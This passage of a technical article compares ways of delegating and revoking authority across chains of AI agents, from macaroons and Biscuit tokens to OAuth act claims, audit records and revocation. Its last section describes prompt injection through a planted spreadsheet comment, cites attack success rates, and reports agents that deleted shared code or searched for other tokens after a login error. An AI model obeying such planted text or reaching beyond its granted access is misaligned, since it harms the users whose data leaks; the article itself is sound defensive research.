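The store adds the first restriction and gives the report agent the identifier, the restriction and t₁. At midnight the report agent adds the second restriction and uses t₁ as the key to compute t₂. It gives the chart agent the identifier, both restrictions and t₂, but not t₁. The chart agent can't remove the second restriction because it would need t₁, which it can't recover from t₂. When the chart agent makes a request, the store recomputes the sequence from K and compares the result with t₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

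Neuman's bearer proxies worked in a similar way, but each hop needed a new key. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, computing a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while generating an RSA key pair took 54,000 microseconds, about 19,000 times as long. Newer signature methods have made the speed advantage of keyed hashes much less important.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service. The report agent could make the macaroon valid only if the chart firm's login service confirms that a particular employee is logged in. The chart agent would get a short-lived confirmation from that service and present it with the macaroon. The file store needs no relationship with the login service, because the macaroon contains an encrypted key for checking the confirmation.

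The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can also create unrestricted macaroons. This is fine if the file store issues macaroons for itself. But if ten services had to accept the same macaroon, an intruder who broke into any one of them could forge macaroons for the other nine.

Biscuit, a token format from an open-source project at the Eclipse Foundation, uses digital signatures so that any service with the issuer's public key can check a whole token but can't forge one. The issuer signs a first block that lists the rights. A holder can then add a block of restrictions and sign it. Each signature also covers the public key for the next block.

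Biscuit's documentation includes an example token that gives access to three files. The token grows from 249 to 385 bytes when its holder adds a block restricting it to reading file 1. It then can't be used to write to file 1 or read file 2. The service looks for rights only in the first block, so adding rights in a later block doesn't increase the token's access.

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adapts Biscuit for AI agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) calls the protocol's credentials invocation-bound capability tokens. The first block sets the rights, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of further delegations, which is three by default. Each delegation adds a block that identifies both agents, gives a reason for the delegation and may narrow any of these limits. A plain Biscuit token need not identify the agents.

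| Delegations added to the token | Size in bytes | Time to check, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 940 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1,316 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2,448 | 0.75 |

These figures are for the version written in Rust, running on one laptop. In ten runs with two agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2.7 seconds.

Prakash also reports that AIP blocked all 600 attempted attacks (six attacks, each repeated 100 times), while ordinary signed tokens blocked two-thirds. The two attacks that ordinary tokens missed were delegating too many times and leaving out the reason for a delegation, both of which break AIP's own rules. The tests therefore show that the software enforces those rules, but they don't compare AIP with a well-run OAuth server, which Prakash leaves for later work.

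Niyikiza's tokens also use signatures and need no server at each hop. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden asked why the draft didn't use macaroons, and pointed out that the earlier tokens in the chain stay valid. Niyikiza, who signs as Niki (2026), replied that the tokens have to work across organisations, where services shouldn't share a secret. The chart agent receives a copy of the report agent's token, but can't use it without the report agent's private key. An intruder who steals that key gets all the report agent's authority until the token expires or someone revokes it.

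### One spreadsheet under both approaches

Suppose Nadia can read and write 5,000 files. At 6 p.m. on Thursday, she lets the report agent read the twelve monthly sales spreadsheets until noon on Friday and allows two further delegations. At midnight, the report agent brings in the chart agent for an hour. The chart agent uses a conversion tool, which has to open the March spreadsheet in the file store. The table shows the authority at each hop, using the short token lifetimes that Sweeney recommends for the central server.

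| Holder | Rights | Delegations left | Expiry with a central server | Expiry with offline narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Read and write 5,000 files | Not limited | None | None |
| Report agent | Read 12 spreadsheets | 2 | 15 minutes, then a new token, until Friday noon | Friday noon |
| Chart agent | Read the March spreadsheet, up to ten times | 1 | 15 minutes, then a new token, until 1 a.m. | 1 a.m. |
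| Conversion tool | Read the March spreadsheet once | 0 | 12:10 a.m. | 12:10 a.m. |

With the central server, the report agent needs 72 tokens to cover its 18 hours, the chart agent needs four, and the tool needs one. The server compares rights whenever one agent delegates to another. If the chart agent requests the February spreadsheet, the server denies the request because the chart agent's authority covers only March.

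With offline narrowing, Nadia's company signs one token at 6 p.m. The report agent adds a block to it at midnight and the chart agent adds another, both without contacting the company. The conversion tool presents the resulting token to the file store, which takes three steps.

1. It checks the first block with the company's public key and follows the signatures through the two added blocks.
2. It counts two delegations, which is the maximum.
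3. It applies all the limits together, by the same intersection rule as for proxy certificates. The tool may read only the March spreadsheet, and only until 12:10 a.m., the earliest of the three expiry times.

If the tool tries to bring in yet another program, the store counts three delegations and refuses.

The offline token can't enforce "once" or "up to ten times" by itself because using it doesn't change it, so the store has to keep count. Spending limits have a similar problem. If the report agent may spend $5, it can give six chart agents $1 each. Every token passes the check because $1 is less than $5, but together the agents can spend $6. Prakash leaves adding up the spending to the surrounding software. A central server that handles every request could keep a running total, though Sweeney's draft doesn't require a total across several agents.

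The long expiry time is a weakness too. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, because the first version of AIP has no working way to revoke them. To follow that advice, Nadia's company would need a server that issues new tokens throughout the night. The agents could still delegate without the server, but only until the current token ran out.

### Choosing between them

Speed is a poor reason to prefer either approach. SAGA's 165 milliseconds include network travel between continents, while Prakash ran AIP on a single machine, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both delays are small next to the seconds a language model takes to answer.

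Whether the server is working at midnight and can keep up with requests matters more. In WLCG's 2024 trial, token requests overloaded some servers, and agents that start many short-lived helpers could create a similar load. Nadia's one report already needs 77 tokens if each lasts 15 minutes. One-hour tokens would reduce that to 20 but give a thief more time to use a stolen one. In Sweeney's design, the server also handles every file request, so an outage stops all work immediately. With offline narrowing, only an outage of the file store would stop Nadia's report before the token expires.

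Offline tokens are also easier to use between organisations. The file store needs the public key of Nadia's company, but it doesn't need an account for the chart firm or a connection to that firm's servers. SAGA requires both firms to register with the same Provider, and Syros and colleagues have not designed a way for several Providers to work together. Central designs can avoid this requirement. Sweeney's server must accept agents it has never seen before, so the chart agent can identify itself with a new key, although the server may still ask for Nadia's approval before giving it a token.

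Both approaches enforce limits without an agent's cooperation, but they rely on each agent to choose sensible limits for the next one. A careless report agent could give the chart agent nearly all of its own authority. A central server can add a company rule, such as a limit of one file at a time for outside firms. With offline narrowing, the company would have to put that rule in the first token or rely on the file store to apply it.

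AIP and Sweeney's draft also differ in who generates an agent's keys. Under AIP, an agent that starts a short-lived helper generates the helper's key pair, a practice Crispo and Christianson objected to in older designs. In Sweeney's draft, each agent generates its own. The difference matters little if one company runs both agents, but a chart firm that might later be held responsible for a leak should create its own key.

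A central server works best inside one company, for long jobs where administrators may need to cancel access quickly or limit total use. Offline narrowing works best for short tasks that pass through several firms, or where connections are unreliable. A company could also combine the two by issuing short-lived tokens centrally and letting agents narrow them offline. Another draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), describes its offline checks as complementary to an online delegation server.

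### When permissions don't translate

A program has to know what two permissions mean to decide whether one is narrower than the other. Suppose the report agent may "read" the March spreadsheet and the chart firm's software asks to "export" it. "Read" may cover exporting if that only means downloading a copy, but not if it also means sending the copy to the chart firm's customers.

Niyikiza's draft avoids guesswork by comparing tool names as exact strings and using a fixed set of restrictions that software can compare mechanically. The store would therefore refuse "export" even if it meant the same as "read". Biscuit adds the new restriction to the old ones and requires the request to satisfy them all, so it doesn't need to compare permissions. This can't widen the rights, but the store still has to interpret every restriction, which is the problem that left most restricted proxies unused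 on grids.

Even when both sides understand a restriction, it may lose its effect at a later hop. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a rule about who may receive some data has to bind every agent and tool that later handles it. Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it to someone else. If Nadia's grant requires sales figures to stay inside the company, sending them to the chart agent breaks that rule however narrow the agent's token is, because the agent belongs to another firm.

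### When the agent doesn't know what it will need

Zhou and Zhang note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority. The report agent may discover only after opening the March spreadsheet that the prices are in a different folder. Narrowing its authority can't help, because it needs more. If the chart agent needs February as well, it can ask the report agent, which has access to all twelve months. But the request for the prices has to go back to Nadia, who is on a flight.

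In Zhou and Zhang's survey, some systems choose the initial permissions by comparing the task description with the available permissions. Cryptography can stop later agents from expanding those permissions, but it can't correct an initial selection that was too broad.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that fixed tokens are the wrong basis for delegation because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They treat a delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which the access-control system checks at each request. The user sets boundaries on resources instead of listing every action, so an agent might be able to edit proposals but not budgets.

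The framework adds these rules to a company's existing permissions instead of replacing them. When the chart agent asks for a spreadsheet, the system would check three things.

1. Nadia herself may read the file under the company's ordinary rules.
2. An unbroken series of valid delegations leads from Nadia to the chart agent.
3. The file lies within the boundaries of those delegations.

If the company takes away Nadia's access to a file at 2 a.m., the agents lose it too, and nobody has to replace their tokens. Ibrahim and Li of Huawei provide proofs that their additions preserve the company's existing policies. They also tested the framework's speed on large artificial sets of permissions. But the approach needs an up-to-date record of delegations at every request, so it gives up the main advantage of offline tokens. Nadia also still has to decide where to set the boundaries, and if she leaves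 out the price folder, the report agent can't open it.

### When a service ignores the limits

Every offline design assumes that the service receiving a token checks it properly. Prakash acknowledges that a service can grant access it shouldn't if it skips the signatures, ignores the restrictions or accepts expired tokens, and that cryptography can't prevent this. That is a big assumption for AI tools, because many MCP servers don't authenticate their callers, and narrowing a token gives no protection on a server that lets everyone in.

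Sweeney's server reduces this problem by checking the limits before the request reaches the service. The file store can continue to accept an ordinary OAuth token and needs no special support for agents. The server can enforce "read the March spreadsheet only" even if the credential it uses opens the whole store. This works only if the agent has no other way into the store. If the report agent also has an old API key, it can bypass the server.

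Surapani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should authorize each tool call when it happens, rather than give an agent broad access at the start and trust it from then on. They propose seven requirements for agent authorization and identify two main gaps in existing methods, which are enforcement while the agent is running and limits on what it can achieve by combining individually permitted actions. Narrower tokens alone don't close the second gap. According to the survey, few documented systems can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and let them challenge it afterwards.

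## Can a chain of agents be audited and shut off?

Narrow tokens don't prevent every leak. Suppose the March spreadsheet turns up at a competitor two weeks after Nadia's flight. Overnight, the report agent had brought in the chart agent, which had used a conversion tool to open the file. An investigator at Nadia's company now has to establish who asked for the work (Nadia), who opened the file (the conversion tool), and who passed on the authority to open it (the two agents). A system can record one of these and lose the others. Grid pilot jobs hid who had asked for the work, and proxy certificates didn't record who had passed on the authority.

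### What nested *act* claims record

After three hops, the conversion tool's token for the file store could look like this.

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "exp": 1796947800,
  "scope": "read-march-spreadsheet",
  "sub": "nadia",
  "act": {
    "sub": "conversion-tool",
    "act": {
      "sub": "chart-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost *act* claim identifies the current actor, and each claim nested inside it identifies an earlier actor. The report agent acted first, so its claim is the innermost. Jones and colleagues call the nested claims a "history trail".

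The company's authorization server writes this history and signs the token, but the agents sign none of it. The false histories that Sweeney warned about would therefore carry a valid signature. The token exchange standard sets no requirements for trust between the parties, so the store has to decide how much to rely on the server.

An *act* claim may contain only information that identifies the actor, and Jones and colleagues specifically exclude expiry times and audiences. The history in the token therefore doesn't show when the report agent brought in the chart agent, or that the report agent could read twelve spreadsheets while the chart agent could read only one.

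In deciding whether to allow a request, the store must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company learns at 12:02 a.m. that an intruder controls the chart agent. The conversion tool's token lists the chart agent, but a store that follows the standard can't refuse the request for that reason. The authorization server would have to stop issuing tokens for chains that include the chart agent. The grid designers had wanted names in the chain so that a relying party could make this decision itself. But the rule also means that the store doesn't need a policy on every firm that might appear in a chain, which was a burden in Abadi and colleagues' design.

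Two drafts try to make the history more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six sets of rules, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, the lack of a consistent way to describe an actor across different kinds of token.

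### What an investigator can reconstruct

If the file store logs everything useful in the token, the entry for the read might look like this.

```
00:04:12  read  sales/march.xlsx  allowed
          subject=nadia  actor=conversion-tool
          prior=chart-agent,report-agent
          issuer=company-login
```

| Question | What the entry shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The request used Nadia's authority | Whether Nadia wanted anyone to read this file, or had heard of the chart firm |
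| Who acted? | The server issued the token to the conversion tool | Whether a thief presented it, if it was a bearer token |
| Who passed the authority on? | The report agent, then the chart agent | When they did so, with what limits and why |

The authorization server's log can supply the time and scope of each exchange, if the company kept it. But the investigator also needs to know what happened to the spreadsheet after 12:04. Perhaps the conversion tool returned a copy to the chart agent, which sent it to the competitor from the chart firm's own mail account. That message didn't use Nadia's authority, so no *act* claim records it. The investigator would have to ask the chart firm for its logs.

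The history can also end earlier. If the conversion tool had opened the file with an API key shared by all the chart firm's programs, the store's entry would be much shorter.

```
00:04:12  read  sales/march.xlsx  allowed
          key=chart-firm-7
```

This entry doesn't identify Nadia, the tool or either agent. Sweeney (2026) raised the problem on an IETF mailing list in a comment on plans for an auditing standard, and asked for guidance on chains where some hops use cookies, API keys or session tokens instead of OAuth.

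### Microsoft tokens that left no record

In September 2025, Microsoft disclosed a vulnerability in Entra ID, the login service for its cloud. An attack using it could have left investigators with almost nothing to examine. Each customer organisation has a separate area in Entra ID, called a tenant.

The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found the flaw while studying "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's services use to act for users at other Microsoft services. They are unrelated to the actor tokens in token exchange. As Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all*, a service could use an Actor token for 24 hours to act as any user in the tenant at the service the token was for. The service holding the token chose the user itself and didn't have to contact Entra ID again.

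The vulnerability, CVE-2025-55241, arose because an older interface to customers' directories did not properly check which tenant a token came from. An attacker with a token from their own tenant could have acted as an administrator in someone else's. Microsoft's *Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) first gave it a severity score of 9.0, then corrected the score to the maximum of 10.0 because Microsoft had overestimated how difficult an attack would be.

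Entra ID kept no log when it issued an Actor token or when a service used the token to impersonate someone. The old directory interface didn't log individual requests either, so an intruder could have read a customer's user records and settings without leaving a trace in the customer's logs. Changes usually produced an audit entry, but it combined the impersonated administrator's account name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Someone who didn't know this would have concluded that the administrator made the change. Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24-hour lifetime, and customers' login restrictions didn't apply to it.

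Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days later. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft told The Stack, a technology news site, that the company had corrected the faulty check and sped up its work to retire the old protocol. In August Microsoft also restricted who could get Actor tokens for the directory interface. It found no evidence in its internal data that anyone had exploited the flaw, but customers had no record of reads with which to check that finding.

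The faulty check let the flaw reach across tenants, but the records were missing because of how actor tokens were designed. In Kerberos constrained delegation, a service must go to the KDC to act for another user, and the KDC can record the request, but actor tokens removed that step.

Microsoft already knew this kind of access was dangerous. Six days before Mollema's report, Kannan (2025) wrote in *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* about services that can impersonate users "without providing any proof of user context". More than 200 engineers had worked on removing such access and dealt with over 1,000 cases. Mollema complains that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many services still use these tokens.

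### The AUDIT session and the privacy objection

Microsoft ran all the services involved and could at least search its own data, but the logs in Nadia's chain belong to several companies. In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session on this problem in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Kühlewind argues that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture part of what happened, but no common method connects the user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. The proposed work would include a standard format for audit records and a way to pass audit information along with each request. Kühlewind's accompanying draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the final action.

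The IETF declined Kühlewind's request in July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and a draft charter for a working group. It also had three use cases, including one for end users and one for companies that set up cloud services. The rules excluded presentations of proposed solutions, so the session was about what the work should cover, not which record format to adopt.

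A complete record would also reveal a great deal about the user. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a flight to a job interview. A log of visits to airline websites shows that the person may be travelling, but the instructions to an agent could also reveal a medical condition, a budget, and the wish to keep the interview secret from an employer. Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. A service can learn that a program is an agent, or that it has permission for an action, without learning whose agent it is.

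Business partners have a similar objection. If an outside provider ran Nadia's file store, the provider could see from the token above which firms her company uses for reports and charts. It could also see whose conversion tool the chart firm relies on, which the chart firm might not want its customers to know.

One compromise is to give the store less information and keep the full record elsewhere. Jones and colleagues advise including only the necessary data in a token and allow a pseudonym in place of the user's name. The authorization server could keep the names, much as the person server does in Hardt's draft, but investigators would need the authorization server's help. Each service would need a different pseudonym for Nadia, or the services could compare their logs and connect her activities.

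### Expiry and online checks

Auditing is often too slow to stop an active intruder. The simplest way to shut off an agent is to stop renewing its credential and let the current one expire. How long this takes depends on the credential's lifetime, L, and on whether the intruder can renew it.

A thief who has only a copy of the credential can use it for at most L. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the credential's life, the average is L/2. An intruder who controls the agent can renew the credential just as the agent would. If the company needs time D to notice and stop the renewals, the exposure can last up to

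D + L.

Suppose an intruder takes over the report agent at midnight and the company stops renewals at 2 a.m., so D is two hours.

| Situation | 15-minute credential | Eight-hour credential |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies it just after issue | 15 minutes | 8 hours |
| Thief copies it at a random moment | 7.5 minutes on average | 4 hours on average |
| Intruder controls the agent | Up to 2 hours 15 minutes | Up to 10 hours |
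| Credentials needed for eight hours of work | 32 | 1 |

A short credential lifetime helps most against a thief who can't renew the credential. When the intruder controls the agent, most of the 2 hours and 15 minutes comes from slow detection, so shortening the lifetime to five minutes would reduce the total by only ten minutes.

Short lifetimes can't replace narrow permissions, because software can do a lot even in 15 minutes. At ten reads a second, an intruder could open 9,000 files in that time and 288,000 in eight hours. The intruder could open the twelve spreadsheets that the report agent may read in just over a second.

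The store can also check the token with the authorization server at every request. The exposure then falls to D plus however long the store reuses an earlier result. If it reuses results for one minute, the intruder loses access by 2:01 a.m. even with an eight-hour credential. But if the server is down, the store must either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check.

In a chain, the company also has to cancel the tokens that agents obtained from one another. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and that passing a revocation from one to the other is not a general feature of the protocol. The old token's expiry time may influence the new one's, but the standard doesn't require this.

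Suppose the company revokes the report agent's token at 12:30 a.m., and its authorization server neither links each new token to the one it came from nor limits the new token's expiry time. A token the chart agent obtained at 12:29 works until 12:44. If the chart agent exchanges it at 12:43, the conversion tool gets a token that works until 12:58. Each further hop can add almost 15 minutes. The server can prevent these extensions by never letting a new token outlast the old one, or by rejecting every token derived from a revoked one, as Dantuluri and Sundi's broker does.

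### Cancelling one link

Rejecting every derived token can stop too much. Suppose Nadia also has a budget agent, which separately brought in the same chart agent for another task. If she cancels the report agent's delegation, should the chart agent stop?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of delegations still leads to it from the user. Let G be the network of agents and delegations, and let reach(G) be all the agents that such a path connects to the user. If someone cancels delegation e, the agents that should lose their authority are

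T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where the minus sign removes every agent in the second group from the first.

In Nadia's case, cancelling the report agent's delegation does not cut off the chart agent or its conversion tool, because both still have a path through the budget agent. A system that cancels everything below the cancelled delegation would wrongly stop both. This qualifies Karp's demand that revoking one grant cancel every grant further down the chain. Grants that depend on the cancelled one still end, but an agent with an independent grant can keep working.

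Cancelling a delegation can also stop too few agents when the chain crosses companies. Suppose the report agent uses an in-house formatting agent, which uses an outside translation agent. If Nadia cancels the formatting agent's delegation, both agents should stop. But if her company's system tracks only its own agents, the translation agent keeps running.

The system also has to consider multiple cancellations together. If Nadia cancels both delegations to the chart agent, the chart agent and the conversion tool have no path left. A system that considers each cancellation separately finds another path each time, so it stops neither the agent nor the tool.

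VERA lets the file store check the result without asking a central server. The store needs signed records of the delegations and cancellations, and a signed list of all the agents that had authority. Each agent that keeps its authority must have an intact path from the user. For each agent that loses its authority, a signed list of all the delegations it accepted must show that any remaining ones come from other agents that have also lost theirs. Every agent on the original list must be in exactly one of these two groups.

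Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, more than one agent had delegated to the same agent, and in eight, agents run by different organisations shared one. The software verified the correct result in all 500 runs. It also preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where cancelling everything below the link would have stopped an agent that still had authority. The repetitions make the sample look larger than it is, and the results don't show how common shared agents are in real companies. In randomly generated networks, which Liu and colleagues describe as stress tests, cancelling everything below the link wrongly stopped an average of 5.9 agents in the smallest networks and 79.7 in the largest.

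After a cancellation, an agent should keep a permission only if another path carries that same permission. If the report agent let the chart agent read the March spreadsheet and the budget agent let it read a price list, cancelling the report agent's delegation has to end the chart agent's access to the spreadsheet. Liu and colleagues define their list of agents separately for each permission. This would handle the case, but a company would need a separate record for every permission it wants to cancel.

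The rule also doesn't suit every reason for cancelling. If an intruder controls the chart agent, the company should cancel all of that agent's authority, including what came from the budget agent. VERA's path rule doesn't cover actions that need approval from two people at once. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how the cancellation reaches the store. A store that hasn't received it will still find a valid path and let the agent in, so a company using VERA would want short lifetimes or online checks.

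### Work already under way

Cancelling an agent's authority doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after the agent above it changes its plan, and that stored results can outlast access to their source. Suppose Nadia's company cancels the whole chain at 12:05 a.m., a minute after the conversion tool read the March spreadsheet. The store will refuse the next read once the cancellation reaches it. But the tool still has its copy and may have sent another to the chart agent, and using those copies doesn't require Nadia's authority. Her company has to rely on the chart firm to delete them.

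The chart agent may also have scheduled an email with the finished chart for 8 a.m., from its own firm's account. Nobody checks Nadia's token when the email goes out, so the agent would have to check just before sending it that she still approves.

If the connection drops before the report agent gets a reply to its save request, the agent can't tell whether the report was saved. Trying again could create a duplicate. If the company then cancels the agent's access, the agent can't check the folder, so a person has to check the store's log.

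The company could avoid some of this by giving agents a few minutes to finish or undo what they have started. That makes sense if Nadia has changed her mind about the report. But if an intruder controls one of the agents, the delay helps the intruder, which is worse than leaving the report half-finished.

### Records and responsibility

Flanagan suggests that the strongest reason to identify an agent may be to determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Logs can help with part of this. If the log shows that the conversion tool opened the payroll file with a token for the March spreadsheet, the store failed to enforce the token's limits. If the tool opened only the March spreadsheet, the log shows that the tool had permission. The log can't show whether the report agent should have chosen that chart firm, or whether Nadia's instructions allowed it to use an outside firm.

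The investigator can't necessarily answer these questions by rerunning the report agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do.

The chart firm might also deny that its agent took part. The best evidence against that denial is the *act* claim, but it comes from Nadia's company's own server, and the company could have put any name in it. Crispo and Christianson's flight-booking dispute had the same problem. A statement signed with the chart agent's own key would be stronger evidence, and VERA's signed lists of accepted delegations are a step toward this. But a valid signature proves only that someone used the key, and the chart firm could reply that an intruder had stolen it.

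The law may not settle who should pay, even if nobody disputes the facts. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its instructions. Nadia's company would probably have to rely on its contract with whoever runs the report agent.

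## What if an agent with a valid credential is misled?

An AI agent can do damage while using a valid credential within the credential's limits, on a machine that nobody has broken into. Suppose the March spreadsheet has a column for customer comments, and a stranger has written a comment meant to steer any AI agent that reads it. The report agent opens the file with Nadia's permission, treats the comment as part of its task and emails the sales figures to an address the stranger controls. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

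### Why an agent differs from a grid job

A physicist chose the program that a grid job would run. The data could change the job's results, but it couldn't make the program do a different task unless an attacker exploited a bug. A language model processes instructions and data as one body of text, and all of it can affect what the agent does next. Anyone who can put text in a file, web page or email that the agent will read may therefore be able to choose its next action.

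Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted text causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. The agent becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Protections against credential theft don't help, because the credential hasn't been stolen. The agent itself makes the request, so a token tied to its key still works, and the token's *act* claim is accurate.

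The agent can't ignore everything it reads, because it needs some of that text to do its job. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to send a summary to a partner's contact. A company directory lists Alice as the contact, but a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory entry fills in a detail of something the user has already allowed, whereas copying in Bob would need a new permission. To tell these apart, a system has to track where each piece of text came from and which decisions that source is allowed to determine.

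Models vary widely in how often they follow such text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 models complied at least occasionally, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more recent test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 720 attempts per model. On average, 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and none succeeded when the safeguards were on. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. Better models clearly reduce the risk, but an attacker can plant the same text in thousands of files, so even a rate near 0.1% doesn't justify giving an agent unlimited rights.

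An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. Another got a login error and started searching for other tokens.

### The grid designers' answer

Tuecke and colleagues had already considered a delegate that acts against its user. To guard against an attacker on the machine that ran Steve's file transfers, they limited the proxy's rights and lifetime.

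Limiting a credential's rights also works well when an agent is misled. If the report agent's token covers only twelve spreadsheets, no comment can make the file store open the payroll file. The store refuses the request whether the attacker broke into a machine or wrote a persuasive sentence. Tuecke and colleagues also point out that a stolen proxy exposes only one user's privileges. A charting agent that uses one powerful key for all its customers lacks that protection.

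The time limit is less useful, because injected text takes effect while the agent is working and its credential is valid. If the agent reads the comment at 12:04 a.m. and sends the email at 12:05, a 15-minute token is no safer than an eight-hour one.

Steve's limits were also easier to write because he knew which two files the transfer needed. Nadia has to allow more, and a misled agent can use everything she allows. Her agent may also read hostile text during ordinary work, whereas an attacker had to break into Steve's transfer service.

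Steve's proxy also did not control where a file's contents went after someone had read the file. For an agent that can send email, that gap matters more than its token's lifetime.

### Two permissions that add up to a leak

Muruaga's main example is an agent that has permission to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. The file store checks the first permission and the mail service checks the second. Each check is correct for the request it covers, but together they let the agent email a confidential document to a stranger.

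Nadia could prevent the leak by withholding either permission. Noyan argues for this kind of prevention in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, even if someone manipulates it. But the report agent has to read the figures and may also have to deliver the report.

She could instead allow email only to her manager. Ordinary OAuth scopes rarely express such a limit. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) observes that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as listing contacts, so the server can't tell the action the user wanted from any other the scope permits. Zhou and Zhang describe how a limit can get lost even if the user's policy states it correctly. The policy is "send this summary to Alice", but the system issues a credential for just "send mail". The mail service verifies the credential and delivers the summary to Bob.

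The two permissions can also belong to different agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company can combine. Suppose the report agent can read the spreadsheet but can't send email, and the chart agent can send email but can't read the file store. If the report agent passes the figures to the chart agent, the chart agent can leak them by email. Narrowing authority at each hop doesn't prevent this, because neither agent has more authority than Nadia gave it.

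### Checking each action against earlier ones

Muruaga, an independent researcher, proposes that a gateway outside the language model remember what the agents have done and check each new action against that history. Every tool call has to pass through this gateway. At the start of a session, the gateway creates a signed record of the user's grant, which has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources that agents may use, A the types of action they may take, and D the classes of data they may handle. X lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading a confidential document and sending external email. When one agent brings in another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the limits for the second agent's role:

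(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can be removed and bans added, but neither change can be reversed. The history covers every agent in the chain, so if the report agent has read the spreadsheet, the gateway can stop the chart agent from emailing an outsider.

Some leaks involve no banned pair of actions. For example, an agent might read a document, save a copy and then send the copy internally. The gateway can therefore also ban longer series of actions that occur in a particular order.

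The session also has budgets, including limits on the number of delegations, irreversible actions and computing costs. One budget caps the total potential damage, which Muruaga calls the blast radius. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1. In Muruaga's illustration, a shared team document scores 0.40 and external email 0.78. Suppose the report agent starts with a limit of 1.0 and opens a shared document. It has 0.60 left, too little to send an external email. By default, an agent further down the chain gets 70% of the previous agent's limit and inherits what that agent has already used. The chart agent would therefore have 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 left, too little to open another shared document.

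The gateway also checks that:

- the agent has a verified identity in the chain
- the request belongs to the current task
- the action fits the purpose declared at the start
- any high-impact action has a one-time approval
- the audit log is available, since the gateway refuses to act without a record

### What the proof assumes

Muruaga proves that, under certain assumptions, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. For example, if a leak requires both reading and sending, and the list X bans that pair, the gateway refuses whichever action comes second because the history already contains the first.

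The list must contain at least one necessary pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent. The gateway must also check actions one at a time. If it checked a read and a send at the same time, neither would appear in the history yet and both could pass. The list must not change during the session. The proof is sound, but the company still has to write a complete list, which is the hardest part.

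The gateway lifts the ban on a pair of actions if the user declares at the start that the task needs both. Nadia would need this exception if her report has to go to an outside client, and the proof would then no longer cover the leak she fears. If the report goes only to colleagues, the company can keep the ban by treating internal and external email as different types of action.

### What the experiments found

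Muruaga tested the system on three public collections of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), software checked, without running a language model, whether the gateway would block each attack. For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran a live model and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. This simulates a model that the attacker has already misled, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

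| Test and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway | Success with one pair missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB, stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
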